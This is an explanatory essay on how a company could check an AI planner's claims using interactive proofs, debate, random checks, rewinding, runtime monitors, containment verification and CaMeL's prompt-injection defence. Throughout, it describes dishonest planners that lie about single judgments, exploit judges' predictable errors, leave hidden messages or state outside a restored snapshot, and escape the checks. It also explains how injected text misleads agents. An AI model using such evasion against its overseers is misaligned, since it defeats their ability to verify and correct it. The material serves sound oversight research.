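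Sumcheck, the procedure that also helps to prove which model wrote an answer, uses this fact to test the claim about the four cases. Write p(x, y) for x + y − xy, with the planner as prover and the company as verifier:

1. The planner claims that the values of p in the four cases add up to 3.
2. It leaves x open, adds up the two cases for y, and sends the result: p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) = x + 1. The company checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
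3. The company picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 3, and puts it in place of x. The planner's line gives 4 there, so the planner now has to defend the number 4.
4. The planner sends p(3, y) = 3 − 2y. The company checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 3 and 1, add up to 4.
5. The company picks another random number, say 5. The planner's new line gives 3 − 10 = −7, which is 0. The company works out p(3, 5) for itself, also gets 0, and accepts.

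A planner that claimed all four cases were true would have to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It could send the constant 2, which equals the correct line x + 1 only at x = 1. If the company picks 3, the planner has to defend the value 2 when the correct value is 4, so it must lie again in the next round. Each of the two rounds gives it at most a one in seven chance of escaping detection, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/7. With a prime near a billion instead of 7, this bound falls to about two in a billion.

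The company evaluates the formula only once, in the last step, even when there are 40 variables and a trillion cases.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, describe two results that built on this idea. Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a verifier whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, even if it needs an impractically long time. A typical example is working out who wins a board game of limited length. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund then proved that MIP = NEXP. MIP allows several provers who can't communicate with each other, and NEXP includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

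### A question the engineer cannot answer

Now suppose part of the formula is the engineer's judgment. Say x is 1 if the plant runs at night, y is 1 if a trainee is in charge, and h(x, y) is 1 if the engineer thinks the plant is safe under those conditions. She can answer for each of the four combinations of x and y.

To complete the sumcheck procedure, the company needs h(3, 5). It would have to ask the engineer whether the plant is safe when "runs at night" has the value 3 and "a trainee is in charge" has the value 5. That question has no answer, so the company cannot complete the procedure.

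The company could try to calculate the missing value from answers that do exist. Exactly one polynomial of the simplest suitable kind, with no squares or higher powers, matches the engineer's four answers. Its value at (3, 5), modulo 7, is:

h(0, 0) + 4h(0, 1) + 2h(1, 0) + h(1, 1)

If her answers followed "x or y", this would give 0 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is again 0. But every answer appears in the sum, so the company has to ask all four questions. With 20 yes-or-no conditions instead of two, it would have to ask more than a million. The planner could calculate the value from its predictions, but the company would have no quick way to check it. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard reason that sumcheck fails with an oracle: the verifier cannot efficiently extend the oracle's answers to the finite field.

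The company could instead pick only 0 or 1 as its random numbers, so that the engineer can always answer. But then a dishonest planner can tell the truth about half of the cases and put its whole lie in the other half. The company picks the half with the lie only half the time, and the planner repeats the trick in every round. After 20 rounds, the company catches the lie only if it picked the right half every time, which happens about once in a million attempts.

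### Proofs that work with any oracle

A result about proof systems relativizes if, for any oracle, it remains true when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all query that oracle. Some simple proofs have this property. For example, if the planner claims that there is a work schedule the engineer would approve, it can give the company the schedule, and the company can ask her whether she approves. This takes one question and works for any engineer.

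The opposite claim, that she would approve none of the possible schedules, is much harder to prove. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructed an oracle for which some claims of this kind have no interactive proof. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, gives all such claims an interactive proof when there is no oracle, so the theorem does not relativize. Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that the theorem, which came only a few years after that oracle, surprised the field.

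MIP = NEXP does not relativize either. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), both theorems do "algebrize", meaning they hold again if the proof system can also query a version of the oracle extended to the whole finite field. Chen and colleagues use this kind of access in one of their proof systems, where the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and the verifier needs to query it only once. The polynomial could represent a database, since someone who holds all the entries can calculate the extended values. To extend the engineer's answers in the same way, the company would first need her answer to every possible question.

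Other interactive proofs do relativize. Aaronson and colleagues prove that every problem a quantum computer can solve quickly has an interactive proof with several provers, and that this remains true with any ordinary oracle. The proof is in effect an enormous table that describes the quantum computer's state after each step. The verifier samples entries from one state and checks that they follow from the previous state. When a step uses the oracle, the verifier can check an entry with one ordinary question, so it never needs an answer at a point like (3, 5).

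In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize, meaning that it holds with any oracle, to be relevant to AI safety. The team's reason is that the verifiers will be people, and we can ask people questions but can't read their judgment as a circuit or evaluate it in a finite field. Guan and colleagues' reason is that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have. A relativizing result would still hold if those systems could do things that no current program can.

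The team presents this rule only as a heuristic and has not defined exactly which results count as non-relativizing. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which the team would welcome because non-relativizing methods are often stronger. The rule applies only where something like a human does the verifying. If a program can check the planner's work, as it can for a proof in Lean, other techniques are available.

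The team also considers the rule necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that everyone can query represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machine's own intuition. A planner may be right about a safeguard but unable to break its reasons into steps that anyone could check.

### One false answer in a thousand

Chen and colleagues report that Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proofs relativize for all computations. This rules out a new proof system that relativizes and works for every evaluation. The difficulty arises when a computation queries a random oracle many times and its result depends on all the answers. The verifier would then have to check every answer, which defeats the purpose of the proof.

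One example is the parity of 1,000 yes-or-no judgments, meaning whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. If the planner reports exactly one answer falsely, the parity is wrong. A company that checks k of the answers at random finds the false one with probability k/1,000, so checking 10 answers gives it a 1% chance and checking 500 gives it a 50% chance.

If a formula supplied the answers, the planner could use sumcheck to prove how many are yes. Ten binary digits are enough to number 1,000 questions, so the proof would take ten rounds, and the company would evaluate the formula only once, at a random point of the finite field. The value at that point depends on all 1,000 answers, but each question to the engineer reveals only one.

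Chang and colleagues use parity to show that a cleverer conversation does not help. Here is their argument for 1,000 judgments, with an honest planner that always convinces the company:

1. The number of yes answers is odd. The honest planner says so, and the company accepts after asking the engineer k questions.
2. Some judgment is one that the company asks about with probability at most k/1,000, because the probabilities for all 1,000 add up to at most k.
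3. Change the engineer's answer on that judgment. The number is now even.
4. A dishonest planner still claims that it is odd, and sends exactly the messages that the honest one would have sent before the change.
5. The company can notice a difference only if it asks about the changed judgment. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 1 − k/1,000.

To keep that probability at or below 1%, the company has to ask at least 990 questions. Chang and colleagues use a more lenient standard, in which the verifier accepts true claims more than two-thirds of the time and false ones less than one-third of the time. Even then, the company would need to ask at least 334.

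The dishonest planner in this argument needs no more computing power than the honest one, because it only acts as if one answer were different. It therefore doesn't help the company to assume, as many cryptographic proofs do, that a cheating prover can't do certain very long calculations. Guan and colleagues note that the impossibility results hold even if the proof only has to resist efficient cheaters.

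One check works with every oracle, but it is very weak. Chang and colleagues describe a version for general computations. For the parity of 1,000 judgments, the planner would state the parity of each half. If its overall claim is false, either at least one of these statements is false or the two don't add up to the claim. The company tosses a coin to choose a half and repeats the process, and after ten rounds it has one question left for the engineer. This catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 1,024, about as good as checking one answer at random. The company would have to repeat the procedure about a thousand times to be reasonably confident of catching a lie.

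A sensible rule that approves a chemical plant only if the engineer considers all 1,000 safeguards adequate has the same weakness as an unrealistic rule that approves it when the number of adequate safeguards is odd. The planner needs to lie about only one safeguard, and the same argument about the changed judgment applies.

Such claims remain hard to prove even if the engineer's answers are random. Chang and colleagues prove this with a construction that would correspond to a plant with 1,024 units, each with ten safeguards. A unit is dangerous if the engineer thinks that all ten of its safeguards would fail. If she answered by tossing coins, the plant would have no dangerous units about 37% of the time and exactly one about 37% of the time. If there were exactly one, a company that examined 50 units would have about a 5% chance of finding it. Chang and colleagues show that interactive proofs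 fail in this way for "almost all" oracles, meaning that they fail with probability 1 for an oracle with random answers.

Cryptographers face a related problem when proving computations that use standard functions, such as those for digital signatures. They often redesign the function to suit the proof system. Chiesa and Liu (2020) proved several impossibility results for natural oracles, and consider them strong evidence that this redesign is unavoidable. The company can't redesign its engineer's judgment this way.

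### Human judgment has structure

These results rule out only a method that works for every computation with every oracle. A method could still work for a particular kind of evaluation or judge, and researchers have already found some that do by adding a rival prover, requiring that a few false answers can't change the result, or resetting the prover between questions.

IP and PSPACE are equal without an oracle but differ for almost all oracles. Chang and colleagues used this to refute Charles Bennett and John Gill's proposal that whatever holds for almost all oracles should also hold without one. A proof that fails for random answers may therefore succeed for answers that follow a pattern.

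An engineer's answers usually follow patterns. Suppose the company wants to know which of 1,000 possible wall thicknesses, numbered from thinnest to thickest, are adequate for a tank. An engineer who accepts one thickness will accept every greater one, so her answers change from no to yes only once. If the planner claims that number 412 is the first adequate thickness, the company needs to ask only about 411 and 412. If she rejects 411 and accepts 412, the company knows all 1,000 answers. With a random oracle, those two answers would reveal nothing about the other 998.

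This shortcut depends on an assumption about the engineer, which someone has to write down and which has to be true. If the thickest walls tend to crack when welded, some of her answers will change back to no, and the two questions will not reveal this. The assumption is a partial specification of her judgment. It can be much shorter than a full account of why she accepts a wall, but a dishonest planner will look for the cases where it fails.

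Patterns in human judgment can also help a dishonest planner. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, warns that human judges have many systematic biases that are highly correlated over time and between judges. If engineers tend to overlook a certain kind of corrosion, a planner can hide the flaw there, and asking the same engineer again or consulting a colleague may not reveal it. The oracle model treats the engineer's answers as correct by definition, so even a perfect proof would establish only that she would approve the plan when asked, which might not be what she would want on reflection.

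The company could also try to remove the oracle by training a model to imitate the engineer. The model is a program, so standard proof systems can handle it, and the planner could prove that the model would approve all 1,000 safeguards. But someone would still have to show that the model agrees with the engineer, and a planner that could study the model might find the safeguards on which they disagree.

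## Proof systems that question a human judge

If a company checks a planner's claim about the parity of 1,000 judgments by repeatedly halving them at random, it catches a lie about once in a thousand attempts. It catches lies far more often if a second AI system, which can predict the engineer's answers as well as the planner can, chooses the halves. In each round, the planner states the parity of each half, and the second system picks a half where the statement is false. After ten rounds one judgment is left, and the engineer's answer to it shows that the planner lied. If the planner told the truth, the second system has no such half to pick.

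The company now needs one answer from the engineer instead of nearly 1,000. One of the two systems must be truthful, but the company doesn't have to know which.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed contests of this kind, which they called debates. In their demonstration, two AI agents saw a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, but the judge, a small image classifier, did not. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the agents chose the six pixels.

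They also proved that a debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that Shamir's theorem covers with a single prover. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result relativizes, so the problem can include questions to the engineer. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption for the honest side. Their honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the evaluation itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The simplest of their protocols works like this:

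1. The first debater carries out the whole evaluation and records the result of every step, including the answers it expects from the engineer.
2. The second debater names a step that it considers wrong.
3. The company checks only that step. If the step is a question for the engineer, she answers it. Otherwise the company recomputes it from the earlier results.

If the engineer always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins. The number of questions the engineer has to answer doesn't grow with the length of the evaluation. The company can also question separate copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes a false story harder to keep consistent. If the debater is a language model, the company only has to remove the earlier messages from its context.

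### Judges who do not always agree

People often give different answers to the same question. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The written instructions tell a model to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyze the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment, so the first debater states the probability that a person would see a clear flaw in a given study, such as three-quarters. If the second debater disputes this, the company asks a number of people and compares their answers with that figure.

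The number of people it must ask depends on how sensitive the evaluation is to small changes in such probabilities. The theorem expresses this sensitivity as a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than K × δ. The number of questions grows with K².

Suppose the company approves a plant only if the engineer considers all 1,000 safeguards adequate. If the chance that the engineer approves each safeguard falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the company approves the plant falls from 100% to about 37%. K is then at least 632 and K² at least about 400,000, so the company would do better to ask all 1,000 questions. An evaluation that picks one safeguard at random and follows the engineer's answer has a K of about 1.

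The method may be impractical even when K is small. With K = 1, the protocol as written needs about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. The researchers chose the constants for the proof, and their computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The honest side is guaranteed only a 3/5 probability of winning, although the company can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

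### When neither debater is truthful

The two models are trained by debating against each other while human raters answer the judge's questions. Once the models are in use, no person takes part, and the company trusts the first model's output unless the second objects. If neither model mentions weak ground under a factory, the step goes undisputed and the company accepts the plan.

Chen and colleagues doubt that companies can rely on a truthful debater. They add that debate requires the two models to have equal abilities and the right incentives. The 2018 proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting.

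Malicious-security protocols often need some honest parties too. The 1987 method, for example, needs them to guarantee that the honest firms finish the computation. But rival bidders already have opposing interests, whereas the company has to train two planners to oppose each other.

### Flaws that an honest debater cannot find

A truthful debater can still lose to an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Testing whether a number is prime provides an example. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not show that 91 is 7 × 13. A computer can run this kind of test quickly on a number with 600 digits, while finding its factors can be impractical.

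Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. If only one range contains a factor, a guess is right one time in a million. The honest debater could offer the quick test as an argument here, but a claim about a factory may have no such test.

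Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems avoid the problem by covering only evaluations that a person could have checked by reading the whole record. The honest debater can carry out the same evaluation and find the first step that differs. The problem returns when the debaters may use arguments that are too long or difficult to check this way.

The same three researchers responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by giving the second debater a different job. The first debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, and the prover can challenge those estimates. In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the million claims a probability of 99.9999%, which amounts to expecting one to be false. The prover cannot show that any estimate is noticeably wrong, so its argument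 fails even though nobody has found the factor.

This protection can hurt honest provers. An argument with a million steps that must all be true can be sound, but tiny errors in the estimates are enough to make its conclusion look doubtful. The paper therefore assumes that an honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives such errors. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

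### Checking a single planner at random

Chen and colleagues remove the second debater. They require the evaluation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small share ε of the answers change.

Suppose an evaluation uses 1,000 judgments, and its result stays the same if any 50 of them, or 5%, change. A planner that reports a false result must then have given more than 50 false answers. If the company picks 59 answers at random and puts those questions to the engineer, the probability of missing every false one is at most 0.95^59 = 0.0485. With 270 questions, it falls below one in a million. This bound depends on the share of answers that are false, so 59 questions would also be enough for an evaluation with a million judgments and the same 5% tolerance.

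How robust an evaluation is to wrong answers depends on the plan. Suppose the company approves a plant if at least 900 of its 1,000 safeguards are adequate. A plant with 960 adequate safeguards still passes if 50 answers change. A plant with 880 should fail, but the planner can get it approved with 20 false answers. Asking 59 random questions misses all 20 about 30% of the time. A dishonest planner that also designs the plant can deliberately design it to fall just short of the threshold.

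The company can protect itself by setting the pass mark at 950. A plant with fewer than 900 adequate safeguards then needs more than 50 false answers to pass. However, the company also turns away honest plants with 900 to 949 adequate safeguards.

For a simple count like this, the company could ask the engineer about a random sample and estimate the total without any proof. It needs the planner's help when the evaluation does more with the answers, such as using her opinion of a valve to decide what to ask about the pipe behind it. The most economical of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust evaluations then works as follows:

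1. The planner carries out the evaluation, predicts the engineer's answers, and lists every question with its answer.
2. It sends the company a hash of the list. This hash lets it reveal any single entry later and prove that the entry was on the list.
3. It proves that it has a list matching the hash, and that with these answers the evaluation asks exactly these questions and approves the plan.
4. The company picks entries at random, the planner reveals them, and the engineer answers the same questions.

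In step 3 the engineer's answers are ordinary data, so the planner is proving a claim about a computation that uses no oracle. Standard methods can handle such claims, and the company never has to ask the engineer about a point like (3, 5). For a tolerance of 5%, the protocol uses 40 random entries. The theorem guarantees only that a false result passes at most half the time, so the company repeats the protocol to lower that probability.

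The protocol assumes that the planner cannot find two lists with the same hash, which might not hold against unlimited computing power. The paper's other protocols for robust evaluations hold against any prover, but they have to handle questions that depend on earlier answers. If the planner has not fixed its early answers, it can pick whichever of many nearly correct lists leads to convenient later questions. In the general version, the planner therefore first sends a checksum for each round of answers, and at most one list close to the correct one fits each checksum. As the number of rounds grows, the engineer has to answer more questions and the company has to do more computation.

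### When every judgment matters

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes. If a few mistaken answers could reverse the result, the result would mean little. They suggest that repetition could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Repetition does not help much when a single failure matters. Suppose a plant needs all 1,000 of its safeguards, and the company asks 101 engineers about each one. To hide one bad safeguard, the planner has to falsify a majority of the answers about it, which is 51 of 101,000, or about 0.05%. The company would need to check about 6,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of finding a false one, while asking one engineer about every safeguard would take only 1,000 questions. Asking more engineers about each safeguard leaves the share that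 the planner has to falsify at about 0.05%. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how to formalize the benefit of repetition.

### Rewinding the planner

A company that runs the planner on its own computers can save the planner's state, ask it something, and then restore the state as if nothing had happened. Guan and colleagues use this in place of the hash:

1. The planner works out an encoded record of the whole evaluation, including the engineer's predicted answers, and keeps it.
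2. The company saves the planner's state.
3. It asks for one entry of the record, restores the saved state, asks for another entry, and so on.
4. From these entries, it checks that the record is close to a valid evaluation that approves the plan.
5. It picks some of the engineer's questions at random, recovers the planner's predicted answers from the record, and compares them with her real ones.

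After each restoration, the planner has no memory of the earlier requests, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and the current request. Its possible replies therefore amount to a fixed record, even if it never wrote one. The encoding makes any two records differ in many places, so the company doesn't have to check one particular entry to notice a false record.

In the general theorem, a false result passes one run with probability at most 1/3. With a tolerance of 5%, each run requires asking the engineer 36 questions, and 26 runs bring the probability below one in a trillion. The company also has to read the full description of the evaluation once in advance, and it can reuse that work for every later plan.

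These guarantees hold even against a planner with unlimited computing power and need no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI systems are putting cryptographic assumptions under more scrutiny. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, which if correct give a faster attack on a problem many cryptographic systems rely on.

The guarantee fails if the planner has any storage outside the state the company restores. A planner that could write to a file, reach the internet or leave a message for another copy of itself could record which entries the company had already requested and adjust its later replies. A company that uses a planner through another firm's service would have to trust that firm to restore everything. But the condition is about the computer, not the planner's honesty, so engineers can state it exactly and check it.

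Guan and colleagues tested the method with a judge like the one in the 2018 debate experiment, a classifier that is given six pixels of a handwritten digit. Their evaluation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image, checking each time for a certain digit, and takes the majority result. As they increased the number of sets from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million), the verifier still needed a median of about 76 questions, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result.

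The number stayed almost constant because, at every size, the median evaluation could withstand changes to about 30% of its answers. With a tolerance of only 5%, the same formula gives about 555 questions.

The verifier checked the largest evaluation in about one-eighth of the time it took to run directly. Below about seven million sets, direct evaluation was faster than checking. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These comparisons understate the possible savings, because the experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table, and a real judge takes much longer to answer.

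Guan and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They selected 50 images for which the smallest evaluation was already robust. They also note that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. Their timings assume that saving and restoring the prover takes no time, although with a real model each restoration requires copying its state.

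### What people still have to write down

These methods all need a written description of how the evaluation breaks into questions and what happens to the answers, but none needs a definition of an adequate safeguard or a clear methodological flaw. Chen and colleagues, like Guan and colleagues, write the description as a circuit, a diagram of simple logical operations with places for questions to the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a program in their theorems, but they intend it to stand for instructions in ordinary language, like those for the caffeine review.

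The written part can be very short. In one version of their debate, the first model proposes a plan and justifies it step by step. The instructions are only to check that every step is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. The same instructions could work for a factory or a caffeine review, so premise (3) is much less of an obstacle here. Nobody has to describe a good plan exactly if the planner can give reasons that a person would accept one at a time.

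This version needs an opposing debater, because a single false step can invalidate a justification. If one step in 1,000 is false, 59 random checks miss it 94% of the time, but an honest debater who finds it can point directly to it.

A rival can also help when the planner leaves something out. Suppose the planner lists the risks to a factory and claims the list is complete. A rival who has seen an old drilling record can dispute that claim by pointing out the weak ground. With a single planner, the engineer sees only the questions in the written evaluation. If none of them is about the ground, the planner can answer every question truthfully and still get a dangerous factory approved.

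### Judges who make predictable mistakes

The theorems treat the judge's answers as correct, so they do not protect the company from her mistakes. Robust evaluations tolerate some mistakes, but the planner can add lies until the total exceeds that tolerance. Suppose a bad plant would pass only if more than 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and the engineer is wrong about 30 safeguards because she overlooks a certain kind of corrosion. The planner then needs to lie about only 21 of her answers, since she will confirm the other 30 errors. The chance that 59 random questions miss all its lies rises from under 5% to about 28%. If she is wrong about 51 safeguards, the planner doesn't have to lie about any of her answers.

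The judge's record on ordinary plants is a poor guide to this risk. She may misjudge 3% of the safeguards in a typical plant, but a planner with information about her habits can design one where she misjudges 30%. Her colleagues may share those habits, so asking them may not help.

Debate can be even more vulnerable, because the outcome may depend on a single disputed step, and the honest debater loses if the engineer is wrong about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human answers as random, which covers inconsistency but not a judge who reliably gives the wrong answer to certain questions. They leave open whether debate can work if the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions.

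Irving took up this problem at UK AISI in 2025 in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. As its title suggests, the paper aims to avoid the effects of such errors rather than eliminate them. In the corrosion example, an honest debater who knows that the engineer misjudges drawings of pipes could argue from the inspection records of similar plants instead. This works only if the engineer judges some other line of argument correctly and the rules let the honest debater use it.

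Another UK AISI paper from 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, has the more modest goal of outlining how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained through debate is safe to use. The argument requires the agent to be mostly honest and its work to tolerate some errors. Unlike work on the foundation of a chemical plant, a program of many small experiments might qualify, because researchers can repeat a suspicious one.

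### Plans that nobody can break into questions

Some correct plans may have no justification a person could follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI system might carry out computations for which no record of manageable length would convince a human reader. People may also be unable to describe the evaluation, for example when they train an AI system to do something they cannot do themselves. Chen and colleagues leave this case open.

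A strategy for entering a new market could be such a case. A planner might recommend it because it resembles thousands of earlier successes in ways the planner cannot put into words. The directors could ask whether the budget adds up and whether the firm can hire enough staff, but their main question would be whether customers will come. If nobody can divide that question into easier ones, a debate or a random check would still leave the directors to answer it themselves.

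## Invariants and limits on what a planner may do

Directors who can't tell whether a market strategy will attract customers can still limit its cost to $2 million. A program can enforce that limit at every payment without evaluating the strategy. The limit is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step of a system's operation.

Such rules are only partial specifications, so they are compatible with premise (3), which is about a complete description of a good and truthful plan. Some of them hold even against a planner that is trying to break them. Their value depends on which requirements people can express as rules of this kind, and on how much harm a planner can do without breaking any of them.

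### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor is a program that enforces a rule by watching each step another system is about to take and stopping the system before it breaks the rule. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules such monitors can enforce.

A monitor knows only what the system has done so far, and this limits the rules it can enforce. Call the sequence of steps that a system takes a run, and let p(σ) be true if the rule permits the run σ. An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

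1. The rule judges each run separately. A system obeys the rule if p(σ) is true for every run σ that the system can produce.
2. Later steps cannot repair a violation. If p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, it is false for every run that begins with τ.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. In one of Schneider's examples, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program at its first attempt to send a message.

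A rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service is not a safety property. A seller that hasn't delivered yet might still do so, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a weaker rule, under which a seller that has taken a payment may do nothing else until it has provided the service. The seller can still stop working altogether. A buyer may be better off with a different enforceable rule, such as never paying before the goods arrive.

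A rule against leaking secrets fails the first condition. A program that prints the number 7 may be revealing a secret number, or it may print 7 whatever the secret is. A monitor that watches one run can't distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no output, but this would also forbid harmless runs.

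Monitors can't enforce every safety property either. "No user waits more than ten seconds for a file" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because the user would still be waiting. To enforce a rule, a monitor must observe every relevant step and be able to prevent whatever would break the rule, and the system must not be able to alter the monitor. Schneider adds that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep inside it. The rule about messages works only if its definition of "send" covers them all.

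Several monitors can run at the same time, and the system must then obey all their rules. People can therefore add limits one at a time, and each limit works even if the list is never complete.

### How much a small rule excludes

Proving that a program always obeys a short rule can exclude far more than the rule mentions. The proof about the sorting program, for example, also ruled out intruders who could run any code inside it. Proving any rule that forbids at least one thing a program could do rules out such intruders, because they could do that thing and break the rule.

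Suppose the makers of an online service that adds positive numbers have proved only that its answer is always positive. An attacker who took over the service could make it return zero, so the proof rules out a takeover.

The argument covers only attackers who gain complete freedom. The service would still obey its rule if it gave 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, so the argument does not rule out tampering that only changes one positive answer to another. The argument also covers only what the rule describes. A program can produce the right outputs but reveal a secret through the time it takes.

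For the same reason, the argument offers little protection against a planner that does harm through permitted actions. Suppose the planner sends its payment requests to a verified program that enforces the $2 million limit. No request will let the planner take over the payment program, but the planner can still waste the $2 million through permitted requests. The argument doesn't rule this out, because the contradiction arises only if someone does what the rule forbids.

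The argument also requires proving how a program will behave. Nobody can yet do this for a large learned model, so the proof has to be about the ordinary software between the planner and the world.

### Proving a rule for every possible planner

Moon and Varshney developed a method for such proofs, which they call containment verification. An AI agent acts through a framework, conventional software that takes the model's output and then opens a file, calls a tool or sends data. Their method proves that the framework complies with a policy whatever the model outputs.

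The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body. It assumes only that the procedure returns an action from a fixed menu, so the proof checker has to establish that the policy holds for every action on the menu, in any order. The proof uses no information about the AI's training, abilities or motives.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four kinds of action available to the agent. Under their policy, the agent may read files only inside its assigned folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

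Their theorem involves an abstract model of a safe framework and a detailed model of how the real framework operates. It makes two assumptions:

- The abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- Every step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract model with the same action, and if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

Every step of the detailed model therefore obeys the policy, whatever AI chooses the actions. In the proof, the two models start in matching states, and each detailed step has a corresponding abstract step that leaves them in matching states again. Every abstract step is safe, so every detailed step is too. Moon and Varshney confirmed this with the Dafny proof checker. They also applied the method to two sample agents, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through them.

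This is very close to malicious security because the guarantee covers every strategy the planner could use and doesn't require a description of an honest planner. The planner is free to choose an action, just as a firm is free to choose a bid. In both cases, the rules determine what can result from the choice, but not whether it is a good one.

The guarantee holds in the real world only if every effect the AI can have passes through the menu, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover faults in the programming language, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. Engineers usually check sandboxes with audits rather than proofs, and audits can miss flaws. Moon and Varshney mention one in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a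 decade.

The guarantee also weakens as the allowed actions get broader. If one of them is "run any command", a proof that the agent takes only allowed actions rules out little.

Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation. These depend on what the AI's words mean, whereas their method checks only the actions, the data attached to them and the state of the system. This gap is serious for a planner, whose main product is a plan that people read. Any useful menu of actions would include one such as "submit a plan to the reviewers", and the proof would hold whether the plan was true or false.

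### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also puts its safeguards in the software around the model. It defends AI agents against prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains text that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
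2. A second model reads emails and other untrusted material. It has no access to tools and can only return data, such as a name or an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the data and its labels, then allows or refuses the action.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in some messages and tell him that a meeting is at 3 p.m. A hostile message can't add a step to the program, because the second model can't give the planning model instructions. The message might cause the second model to return the wrong address, but the label would show that the address came from an untrusted source, and the policy could block its use.

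The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents against such attacks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while performing comparably on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure than three simpler defenses, at a "comparatively modest utility cost".

These results concern an honest planner that outsiders are trying to mislead. If the planning model is dishonest, keeping hostile text away from it does not help. The policies still apply to every tool call, but they block only actions that someone thought to forbid.

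CaMeL's policies also check one action at a time, so some rules are hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a team responding to cyberattacks, where every incident must have a ticket that someone resolves or passes on before the work ends. A plan that omits the ticket breaks this rule even if each of its actions is allowed.

A monitor has the same difficulty with rules about what must eventually happen. But as Schneider notes, tools that analyze a program before it runs can consider all its possible runs, which a monitor cannot do. We can analyze a plan this way because the planner produces it before anyone acts on it.

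Nikolaou and colleagues added such a check to CaMeL. Their software turns the plan into a map of every state it could reach, and a model checker tests the map against rules such as these:

- always (open(ticket) ⇒ eventually closed(ticket))
- always (isolated(computer) ⇒ approved(computer))

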